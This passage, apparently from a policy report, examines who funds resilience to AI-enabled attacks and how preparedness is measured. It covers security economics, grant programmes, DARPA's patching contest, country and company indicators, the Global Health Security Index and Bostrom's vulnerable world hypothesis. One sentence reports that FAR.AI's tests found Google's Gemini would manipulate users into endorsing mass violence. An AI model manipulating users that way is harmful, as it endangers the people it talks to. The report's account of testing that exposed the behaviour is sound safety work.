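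A neighbour's weakness can also make an operator's own spending not worthwhile. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) gives the example of an airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in but still loads a bomb from another airline's connecting flight, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Two utilities that share a maintenance contractor can face the same problem. In an invented example, a break-in costs 1,000, an unprotected utility has a 10% chance of a direct break-in, and an unprotected neighbour adds a 20% chance of a break-in through the contractor. Protection costs 90 and stops only direct break-ins.

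| Expected cost to one utility | Neighbour protects itself | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| It buys protection | 90 | 290 |
| It does not | 100 | 280 |

Each utility does best by doing what its neighbour does. If neither buys protection, each expects to lose 280 a year, and neither would gain by buying it alone. If both buy, each pays 90. A regulator or trade association that gets both to commit at once could save them 190 each without subsidies.

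### Buyers who cannot judge security

*Why Information Security Is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applies to security an argument that the economist George Akerlof made about used cars. Suppose buyers would pay 120 for a secure product and 60 for an insecure one but can't tell them apart. If half the products are secure, buyers will offer about 90. A company that spends 100 making a secure product loses money and leaves the market, and the insecure products remain. Much like these buyers, a small water utility with no security specialist can't easily tell which of two remote-access devices is more secure. Independent testing would help the utility, as it helped buyers of electrical goods.

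Anderson also compared who paid for cash-machine fraud in the United States and Britain. American banks had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, whereas British banks could often refuse by insisting that their systems were sound. The American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Making the British banks refund customers would probably have done more good than giving them a larger security budget.

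### Voters who reward relief

Governments could do what companies leave undone, but they may gain few votes for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared disaster damage and federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

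The $15 figure may be too high for other programmes. The US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that federal grants for reducing disaster damage save about $6 per dollar. That is still a very good return, yet voters in the earlier study gave no credit for such spending. They may not have known about it, since a levee that holds rarely makes the news. Both studies concern natural hazards, and voters may not treat cyberattacks the same way. But a successful defence against an AI-enabled attack would be even harder to see than a levee.

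### What a subsidy, a mandate, liability and insurance change

A government can persuade the operator to buy the protection by lowering its price or by making the operator bear more of the losses. Figures in the table are in millions.

| Policy | Cost of protection to the operator | What protection saves it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | No |
| Subsidy of 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Yes |
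| Mandate, with an expected fine of 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Full liability for others' losses | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Insurance for its own losses, same premium for everyone | 3 | 0 | No |
| Insurance that charges protected operators 2 less | 3 | 2 | No |
| Full liability, with insurance that charges protected operators 7 less | 3 | 7 | Yes |

Society gains 4 million whenever the operator buys, so the policies differ mainly in who pays and how they fail. Any subsidy above 1 million is enough to make the operator buy, and taxpayers pay that part of the cost. Under a mandate, the operator pays the whole cost, and compliance depends on inspection. If inspectors visit one operator in ten each year, the fine has to exceed 10 million to change the operator's decision, and a small town could not pay that.

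Liability works here if the operator expects to pay more than a fifth of the others' losses. But victims may be unable to prove which company let the attacker in, and a bankrupt company can't compensate them. Liability could also fall on the AI developer, who decides when to release a model and with what safeguards. This is more practical when the model runs on the developer's own servers than when an anonymous group runs its own copy of a foreign open-weight model.

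Insurance by itself spreads losses without necessarily reducing them. If an insurer charges everyone the same premium, the operator loses its own reason to be careful. Inspecting backups and login controls and pricing accordingly restores the operator's original incentive, but that incentive is still too weak here. Insurance becomes more useful once the operator is liable for other people's losses, because the insurer then has a reason to check the operator's precautions. It may not cover the worst case. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market in London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that badly impair a country's ability to function.

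### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised and paid

Grants are another kind of subsidy, and the largest promise of them for AI resilience comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience together, without a time frame (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the next year, spread across life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The New York Times. Approvals are therefore ahead of the schedule promised in March.

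Resilience gets only part of this money. In mid-2026 Zaremba wrote that his programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, about half a percent of the $25 billion. The grants are for biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's impact on young people. Work on model safety and young people mostly concerns AI products, so less than $130 million will reach hospitals, utilities or disease surveillance. Even the full $130 million would come to only about $855 for each of the 152,000 public water systems in the United States.

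On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation's home page still featured Zaremba's essay as the latest news about the programme. One recipient, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has disclosed its award of $17.2 million to look for unfamiliar pathogens by sequencing wastewater and nasal swabs. Within a year it aims to cut the time from collecting a sample to an actionable result from 14 days to three. If cases double every four days, a warning 11 days earlier would arrive when the outbreak is about a seventh as large. SecureBio acknowledges that a system that could protect a whole country would need much more money.

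Other awards from the Foundation since June have been larger. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that, according to the announcement, may otherwise never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million for causes such as community services, the arts and local journalism. Those grants may do good, but a planner should not count them as spending on resilience to AI-enabled attacks.

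The $1 billion of Daybreak subsidies is a separate promise by OpenAI, the company. The subsidies cover OpenAI's own tools, training and support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), so a utility can't use them to hire a technician or replace a controller. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes grants the company made in August to 14 policy projects, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Five of the projects concern resilience, including one by the Nuclear Threat Initiative on sharing information between countries about AI and biological risks.

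### Governments, industry and smaller funders

In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for systemic safety grants, which AISI ran with the country's research councils. The grants paid for research on how AI affects society, including infrastructure and public information. The first round offered £4 million in grants of up to £200,000. AISI later opened a £5 million Challenge Fund that included societal resilience among its priorities.

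AISI's larger fund, the Alignment Project, instead supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts its total above £27 million, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. British spending on AI safety research has therefore grown, but the part aimed at adaptation looks modest.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into the AI Safety Fund, which dates from 2023, along with philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at more than $10 million. Of that, over $5 million went to 11 recipients in the latest round it describes. Most of their projects test or monitor AI models, though one, at the California Institute of Technology, uses AI to detect biological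 threats.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants, worth about $1.16 million in total. Three improve the testing of AI models, two support organisations that defend or coordinate AI safety policy, and none pays for equipment in a hospital or utility.

Philanthropists have funded biosecurity for longer. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been a main funder, including of SecureBio's earlier detection work. Its grants vary widely in size and include $7,500 for a networking event and $400,000 for biosecurity projects at Convergent Research. Sentinel Bio specialises in biological risks and funds DNA screening, among other work.

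| Funder or programme | Promised | Awarded or paid | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $25 billion for health and resilience, no deadline | $1 billion approved in eight months, several hundred million paid | Health, jobs, communities, resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience | No separate total | Over $130 million in preparation by mid-2026; $17.2 million for SecureBio | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
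| OpenAI's Daybreak subsidies | $1 billion | No figure for use so far | Access to its own tools, training, support |
| AISI systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | £4 million on offer in the first round | Research on AI's effects on society |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Over $5 million in one round | Testing AI models |
| Founders Pledge | No total | About $1.16 million in six months | Testing models, policy work |

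The rows don't add up to a meaningful total because they mix cash with product discounts, and money paid with money promised. The table also leaves out ordinary government spending on hospitals, civil defence and cybersecurity, which is far larger and pays for much of the same work under other names.

### DARPA's contest for finding and fixing flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge is one of the few programmes in this field whose results outsiders can check. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced it in August 2023, and the health research agency ARPA-H joined because hospitals depend on vulnerable software. Teams had to build systems to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. The prizes totalled $29.5 million over two years.

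The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew how many there were to find. In the 2024 semifinal, the teams' systems found 37% of the planted flaws and fixed 25%. At the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws, more than three-quarters of those planted, and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That excludes the cost of building the systems, which took some teams two years of work.

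Finalists agreed to publish their systems, and several did so on the day of the results. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for applying the technology to software that critical infrastructure uses. The tools are available, but there is much less public evidence that utilities or hospitals routinely run them. General-purpose models have also improved so much since then that parts of the winning systems may already be out of date. Some of the expertise is being used, however, as Trail of Bits, which came second, now helps OpenAI check and patch flaws in open-source projects through Patch the Planet.

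DARPA started its programme nearly three years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when automated patching on this scale was still only a forecast. If it had waited for the first dangerous model, the results would have come long after similar abilities had spread.

### Four questions for a funder

Before approving a grant, a funder can ask four things.

1. Who would pay for this otherwise?
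2. Will it deliver within the adaptation buffer?
3. Who will maintain it after the grant ends?
4. What result could an outsider measure?

A grant can be worth much less if some recipients would have bought the protection without it. Suppose a government gives 100 operators a subsidy of 1.5 million each, but 60 of them would have bought the protection anyway because they have more to lose. The government then spends 150 million to protect 40 more operators, or 3.75 million for each, which is more than the protection costs. It could do better by subsidizing only operators below a certain size, or by paying the full price for the 40 that need help.

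Maintenance is easy to forget because it falls outside the grant. A sensor network that costs 1 million to install and 200,000 a year to run costs as much to run over five years as it did to install. The organisation managing the money can also close. The Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum then had to take over the fund.

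Here is how three of the programmes above do on these questions:

| Question | DARPA's challenge | SecureBio's detection grant | OpenAI's Daybreak subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pay otherwise? | Few companies in 2023; several now | Other philanthropists, perhaps; there is no obvious commercial buyer | Probably nobody for the smallest utilities, but OpenAI also gains future customers |
| Within the buffer? | Yes, for hacking | One year; the biological buffer is uncertain | Late for some attacks, since similar abilities had spread by late September |
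| Who maintains it? | Volunteers or companies that adopt the code | No committed funder for a national system | Unclear once the six months end |
| Measurable result | Flaws found and fixed, cost per task | Days from sample to result | OpenAI announced spending; it could count fixes installed |

SecureBio's target is useful even if SecureBio misses it, because funders will learn what a faster system costs. The money for Daybreak measures effort rather than results, since a utility could use all of its credits without closing a single security hole. OpenAI could fix this by paying for part of the help only after the utility shows that a repair works.

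### Who should pay for resilience

Critics of resilience funding object, with some justification, that developers create a risk and the public then pays to live with it. Suppose a new model raises each town's expected losses enough to justify buying a protection that costs 3 million. The towns then pay for the developer's decision, or taxpayers do if the national government subsidises the purchase. Either way, the developer has no more reason than before to delay the release or improve its safeguards.

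But making AI developers pay for all resilience spending would be hard. Many attacks do not involve AI, investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and some developers are beyond the reach of the victim's courts. A hospital would also put its patients at risk if it refused to buy backups until courts settled who should pay. Much of this spending would have made sense even before AI.

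A levy on large developers could shift some of the cost back to them without requiring proof in each case. The US oil industry pays a tax of nine cents on each barrel into the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The fund can pay for a clean-up before responsibility is settled, and the government can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the spill. A levy for AI resilience could work similarly, with a public body choosing the grants. It would miss foreign developers who publish their weights for free, and the initial rate would be a guess. But companies could not withdraw from it when money was short or they were unhappy with a grantee, as they can with voluntary giving.

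The other part of the charge is that companies will decide which questions researchers ask. The OpenAI Foundation's finances make this a serious concern. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that a tax filing obtained by the New York Times valued the Foundation's OpenAI holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. If a grantee's research led to a rule that cut their value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.67 billion, more than it has promised to grant in a year. Taylor also chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company.

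Granted AI quotes Catherine Bracy of the advocacy group TechEquity, who sees the OpenAI Foundation as little more than ordinary corporate charity with a grander name. It also quotes Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation and thought the OpenAI Foundation's first $40.5 million in community grants embarrassingly small for its resources. The Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, and it can't easily sell a huge stake in a private company. But American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The rule doesn't apply to it because it is a different kind of charity.

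Funders can also influence research by choosing its topics, without interfering in the results. OpenAI selected its 14 policy projects from more than 400 responses to a call based on its own policy proposals. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the grantees cover a wide political range, and OpenAI invited them to challenge its ideas. Yet none of the 14 project descriptions mentions making AI developers liable for harm.

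Researchers who take industry money do sometimes report problems with their funders' products. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Google helped to pay for. Its tests also showed that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, according to Founders Pledge, and Google then cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and researchers who quietly dropped a topic to please a funder would leave no comparable record.

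Some arrangements make it harder for funders to influence the work they pay for. OpenAI says that its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project does not affect how AISI's programme selects research. SecureBio does detection work and also evaluates AI models, including for companies before release, so it keeps the evaluation team's leadership and budget separate. OpenAI's grant to SecureBio can pay only for detection and does not limit what SecureBio publishes. These terms are better than a general promise of independence, but some pressure remains because SecureBio as a whole would suffer if the grant were not renewed.

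A recipient can reduce that pressure by limiting how much it takes from any one developer. A research group that gets 80% of its budget from one company would close if it lost that money, while a group that gets 15% could publish an unwelcome finding, lose the grant and keep most of its staff. Few groups can limit their funding this way today because independent funders are much smaller than the companies whose products the groups examine.

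## Measuring whether a society is prepared

A foundation that pays for better backups or a ministry that sets up a crisis centre will want to know whether the country is safer afterwards. A year without attacks doesn't show that it is, so researchers have tried to measure preparedness directly, usually with lists of indicators and sometimes by making a service fail on purpose.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI resilience efforts were "uneven and largely untested". They consider plans for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is, in their view, still at an early stage. "Untested" here means that few people have evaluated the measures, not that the measures fail. They also found little information on which AI risks are most likely, so planners often don't know what to test against.

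Some of the available data is opinion. One comparison of how ready regions are for cyberattacks on infrastructure comes from a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries, about seven per country. Such a survey measures confidence, which can depend on the respondent's role. In the SANS surveys, for example, security chiefs sounded much more confident than practitioners that their plants could keep running.

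### Indicators for a whole country

Gandhi and colleagues proposed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework in September 2025 to assess whole countries. It divides indicators into vulnerability (background conditions that make harm worse), coping capacity (what a country can use straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce harm over the longer term).

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
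|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of firms reporting incidents | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; active extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | National response centre; number of security professionals; how widely people install patches | Stockpiles of medicines; trained responders; disease surveillance |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; security standards for infrastructure | Screening of synthetic DNA orders; long-term plans for health emergencies |

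Some indicators apply to every threat, such as national income and tax revenue as a share of the economy. Assessors could fill in the table using statistics, expert opinion or questionnaires for officials.

Gandhi and colleagues want AI developers to use their framework's results before releasing a model. If a country is resilient to cyberattacks, a model with some hacking ability might be a lower priority there. If it isn't, the developer might test the model more thoroughly or make it refuse more requests. This is hard to apply one country at a time, because a criminal in a well-prepared country can attack a hospital in a badly prepared one. The developer would have to set its safeguards for the weakest country its users can reach. Governments can use the framework more easily. A health ministry could cite a poor result on stockpiles when it requests funding.

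When Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, they did not attempt an overall score because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough and no comparable results for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which can make a country look better prepared than it is. The UN's telecommunications agency puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia ranks second in the world for its oversight of risky biological research, even though it scored just 50% and does not require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

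Other entries are weak proxies for what the assessors wanted to measure. One uses the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in place of a count of security professionals. That number is 1.8 million, but most programmers never defend a network. The entry on Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies includes a B-minus grade against a NATO standard, apparently given by the AI model Claude.

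Nobody has yet shown that countries with better results on these indicators suffer less harm from AI. Gandhi and colleagues call their selection indicative and ask others to validate it. They left out loss of control over AI because researchers had not defined it well enough to assess.

### Companies that sell AI agents

A country's resilience also depends on the products its hospitals and utilities buy. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents. It uses 16 indicators to assess how a company's choices affect everyone else's ability to withstand failures.

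Four of the sixteen items concern vulnerability: how widely the company's agents are deployed, how much they can do without approval, whether the company presents them as colleagues, and which uses it forbids. Another four concern coping, such as stopping an agent quickly, keeping records of what it did and repairing the harm. The other eight concern adaptation and include verified identities for agents, public incident reports, testing by outsiders and tools that help other organisations defend themselves.

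For a case study, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience fits its business, such as identity controls, capability tests and security products. It was weakest on promises that could cost the company money, such as emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed by an agent, and detailed incident reports. Microsoft also encourages customers to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers", which the team counts as adding to society's vulnerability.

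The case study shows why counting passages would be a bad way to score a company. Risk thresholds produced the most matches, with 25, but if a model crosses Microsoft's "critical" threshold, the company promises further review and mitigations and does not rule out deployment. The coding also involves judgement. Simons and colleagues report finding no discussion of rapid intervention in the documents, but their table lists software checks that stop an agent's risky actions.

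The paper does not test whether two people reading the same documents would reach the same results, or whether companies that do well on its 16 indicators have fewer incidents. It also stresses that public documents reveal only what a company discloses. A hospital choosing a supplier could still use the indicators as a list of questions, and ask for a demonstration of the shutdown procedure before it signs.

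### Readiness to adopt AI

The names of two better-known indexes suggest that they measure resilience. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index, launched in 2024, compares about 170 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation, and regulation. The 2024 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services by scoring the government itself, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure.

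Both rankings mainly measure whether a country can adopt AI and benefit from it. A country could rank near the top even if none of its hospitals could work for a week without computers. The IMF counts wide internet access as preparation, while Gandhi and colleagues count it as vulnerability, since people who bank and book doctors online lose more in an outage. Both choices make sense for their purposes. Skilled workers and competent regulators help with both adoption and resilience, so the rankings have some relevance to resilience, but they don't show that a country could withstand an attack.

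### A pandemic index and a real pandemic

No index of AI resilience has been tested by the kind of disaster it should help predict, but an index of pandemic preparedness has. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before doctors identified the first Covid-19 cases. *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (GHS Index, 2019) reported an average score of 40.2 out of 100 across 195 countries. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*.

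In 2020 both countries had more Covid-19 deaths per head than most other rich countries. *The U.S. and COVID-19*, a response from the index's producers, said that people had misunderstood the American score, since the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared.

In early comparisons, countries with higher preparedness scores did not tend to have fewer COVID-19 deaths per person. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study of deaths up to July 2020, found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's score on the index and its deaths per million people. For the World Health Organization's own assessments, the correlation was 0.37. A useful measure of preparedness should have produced a clearly negative correlation.

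Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that the correlation across Britain and major EU countries changed from 0.52 early in the pandemic to none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

The link between preparedness scores and deaths also depended on how researchers counted deaths. Well-prepared countries tend to record deaths more completely, which makes them look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares countries 300 days after their first case. Higher-scoring countries did slightly worse on reported deaths, but there was no clear link after the researchers corrected for unrecorded deaths. After they also adjusted for age, each additional 10% on the index went with about 10% fewer deaths, with a plausible range from no difference to about 20% fewer.

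Larger studies still disagree about whether preparedness indexes predict how countries fare in a pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful association between these indexes and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust between people was associated with fewer infections. The paper estimated that if people everywhere trusted one another as much as Danes do, there might have been 40% fewer infections, assuming that trust was the cause.

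*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) instead compared scores with excess deaths, adjusted for age and under-reporting. According to the GHS Index website, the study found lower mortality in the vast majority of countries with strong capacities. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index, so they had an interest in the result. But Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for national income, which could have removed part of the effect of preparedness, because richer countries tend to be better prepared.

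*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the conflict. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link mostly lost statistical significance when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately. This suggests that the index had largely been separating richer countries from poorer ones, though smaller groups also make a real link harder to detect. The study used the 2021 edition of the index, published well into the pandemic, so its results don't show that the index could have forecast excess mortality.

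A donor might therefore be able to use an AI resilience index to identify roughly which countries need help, but not to tell whether a particular country would cope. Evaluating the index would also be difficult because AI-enabled attacks are harder to count than Covid-19 deaths. Those deaths show up in the total number of deaths even when nobody tests for the virus, but an undetected intrusion may leave no public trace. A country that finds and reports many attacks would look less resilient than one that misses them.

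### Testing the service itself

Bank regulators measure preparedness more directly, by giving every large bank the same hypothetical recession and calculating whether it would still have enough capital. In the first big American test, in 2009, 10 of the 19 largest banks fell short, and regulators told them to raise about $75 billion. The government had promised to provide the capital if investors would not.

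European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Officials who fear a bad result have a reason to make a test too easy. The people who write the test scenario for a utility should therefore not work for the utility or for the minister responsible for it.

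Unlike capital calculations, which are done on paper, a live red-team exercise has hired attackers try to break into real systems. In 2023, testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into a federal agency through an unpatched server and went unnoticed for five months. After they told contacts at the agency about the flaw, staff took more than two weeks to install the available patch. The exercise measured how long the intrusion went undetected and how long patching took, which a questionnaire would not have done.

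Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo live attacks like this at least every three years. That interval is too long to keep up with AI. A bank that passed in early 2025 faced testers who had nothing like the hacking models that spread in 2026, so regulators should repeat the test when attackers' tools improve substantially.

Patching time is easier to measure. The telecoms company Verizon estimated in 2024 that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

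### A scorecard for one water utility

A pass mark should depend on when people would start to suffer. Suppose a water utility has 24 controllers, tanks that hold 12 hours of supply, and staff who can run the plant by hand for three days. If the controllers fail, it has 12 hours to switch to manual operation and three days to rebuild them. Two technicians working 12 hours a day can do 72 hours of work in three days, so they have three hours for each controller.

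| Test | How testers run it | Pass mark | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore from backup | Pick two controllers at random for technicians to rebuild on spare hardware from offline copies | 3 hours each | 2 hours and 7 hours: fail |
| Run without networks | Cut outside links and the office network without warning the shift | Manual operation within 12 hours, then safe water for 72 | 5 hours, then 72: pass |
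| Live attack | Start with one stolen office password | Staff shut the testers out within 24 hours and before they reach the pump controls | 9 days: fail |
| Urgent patch | Name a real update on a random day | Every affected device patched or disconnected within 72 hours | 46 of 48 devices: fail |
| Shared shock | Ask suppliers what they could deliver if ten neighbouring utilities ordered at once | Fuel and chlorine for 10 days | Chlorine for 14 days, fuel for 4: fail |

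The two controllers took an average of 4.5 hours each. At that rate, all 24 would take 108 hours, or four and a half days, and the staff would be exhausted a day and a half before the technicians finished. The utility could train a third technician, or find out why one controller took seven hours.

The 72-hour patching mark is a judgement. Allowing weeks would give attackers time to work out the flaw from the fix, but a utility needs time to check that the update won't stop its pumps. Two of the tests, cutting the networks and the live attack, affect the working plant, so someone independent of the testers needs the authority to stop them if the water becomes unsafe.

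### High scores for weak systems

Assessors who rely on public documents tend to treat having a plan as being able to carry it out. Researchers for the Global Health Security Index answered 140 questions about each country from publicly available data, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*. They could usually confirm that a country had a plan, but public data makes it much harder to tell whether staff could carry it out. Assessors could credit a plan only after the country has used it in an exercise within the past year and fixed at least some of the problems the exercise exposed.

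Averages can hide the weakest operator. If nine utilities install an urgent patch in 2 days and a tenth takes 90, the average is 10.8 days, which may look tolerable in a national report but describes none of them. The tenth utility's customers are exposed for 88 days longer than the others'. A regulator should report how many utilities failed to patch in time and how many people they serve. In the invented scorecard, "96% of devices patched" would be accurate but would still hide two ways for an attacker to get in.

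Managers also learn to score well on a test without being better prepared. A utility can improve its patching figures by leaving devices that are hard to patch off its list, so testers should draw their sample from a site visit or a network scan instead of the utility's own records. They should also vary the scenario, since staff who always rehearse losing the same building may cope badly when they lose another.

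Published results can help attackers choose a target. Financial regulators usually keep the results of a firm's live-attack tests confidential and publish only common weaknesses. Secrecy helps protect a water utility that took nine days to notice an intruder, because attackers can't learn that from an automated scan, but it does little to protect a controller that anyone can find with one. A water regulator could publish regional totals immediately and name a utility only if it fails again after six months. If the regulator never named utilities, confidentiality would mostly protect their managers, and customers would never learn that they should keep more water at home.

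## Threats that resilience may not stop

A water utility that fails a live-attack test can fix the problem and take the test again. Resilience depends on chances like this to correct failures, and on having people and equipment left to do so. Some threats could remove those chances because of their scale, speed or irreversibility.

Larger disasters are harder to recover from because recovery usually relies on help from places the disaster missed. If attackers wreck 20 of a country's 2,000 large power transformers, engineers can fit spares within weeks. If they wreck 1,000 and suppliers can build 200 a year, replacing them takes five years, and the factories that build them also need electricity.

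Speed matters when harm outruns the response. The Slammer worm did most of its spreading in about ten minutes, before any technician could act, though restarting a machine removed it. An outbreak is slower but can do far more damage. If cases double every 3 days, they double ten times during a 30-day delay:

**2^(30 ÷ 3) = 1,024**

If cases double every three days, ten cases become about 10,000 while officials spend a month confirming the cause and debating what to do. If contact tracers can handle 500 new cases a day, doubling their number lets them keep up for only three more days. Measures that lengthen the doubling time to six days help much more, because ten cases would then become about 320 in the month.

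If a failure is irreversible, society loses the chance to learn from it. A fungus from Asia, first noticed in New York in 1904, killed roughly four billion American chestnut trees over the next half-century. It spread slowly enough for foresters to study it, and Pennsylvania set up a commission to fight it, but nobody could remove it from the forests.

Even a small yearly chance of an unrecoverable event adds up. If the chance is 1% every year, the probability of avoiding the event for 50 years is:

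**0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60%**

Cutting the yearly chance of the event to 0.1% raises the probability of avoiding it for 50 years to about 95%. Ending the danger sooner also helps. If scientists find a reliable defence after ten years, the probability of avoiding the event is 90% even with a 1% yearly chance.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed those materials from the economy, and other scientists would soon have rediscovered the method even if it had been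 kept secret.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group from committing a crime, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Most people might survive such an event, and resilience would affect how they lived afterwards.

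A technology can be a black ball without being easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He also describes other dangers, such as weapons that reward whoever strikes first, but the danger from small groups is the most relevant to widely diffused AI.

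Bostrom finds it plausible that threats of punishment can't deter more than one person in a million. If ten million people could carry out an attack, at that rate at least ten would be willing to. He estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of attackers needed could be anything from one to many thousands.

Bostrom's general solution is extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. In his most intensive example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings for signs of an attack. He leaves others to weigh the serious objections to such a system. One is that surveillance could itself cause irreversible harm. If it removed a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe but carried a 0.5% yearly risk of permanent dictatorship, the probability of avoiding both for 50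 years would rise from 60% to 78%. If it only halved the original risk, that probability would barely rise.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. That is a fair challenge to claims that such a trend exists, but a long record of small attacks would not rule out a sudden discovery that makes mass destruction easy.

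Another pessimistic argument is that some technologies favour the attacker however much both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, think missile attacks on a ship are probably an example. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at. With 10 missiles and 10 interceptors, two missiles get through on average, and with 100 of each, 20 get through. The ship can't surround itself with a complete wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

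### Blocking one step of an attack

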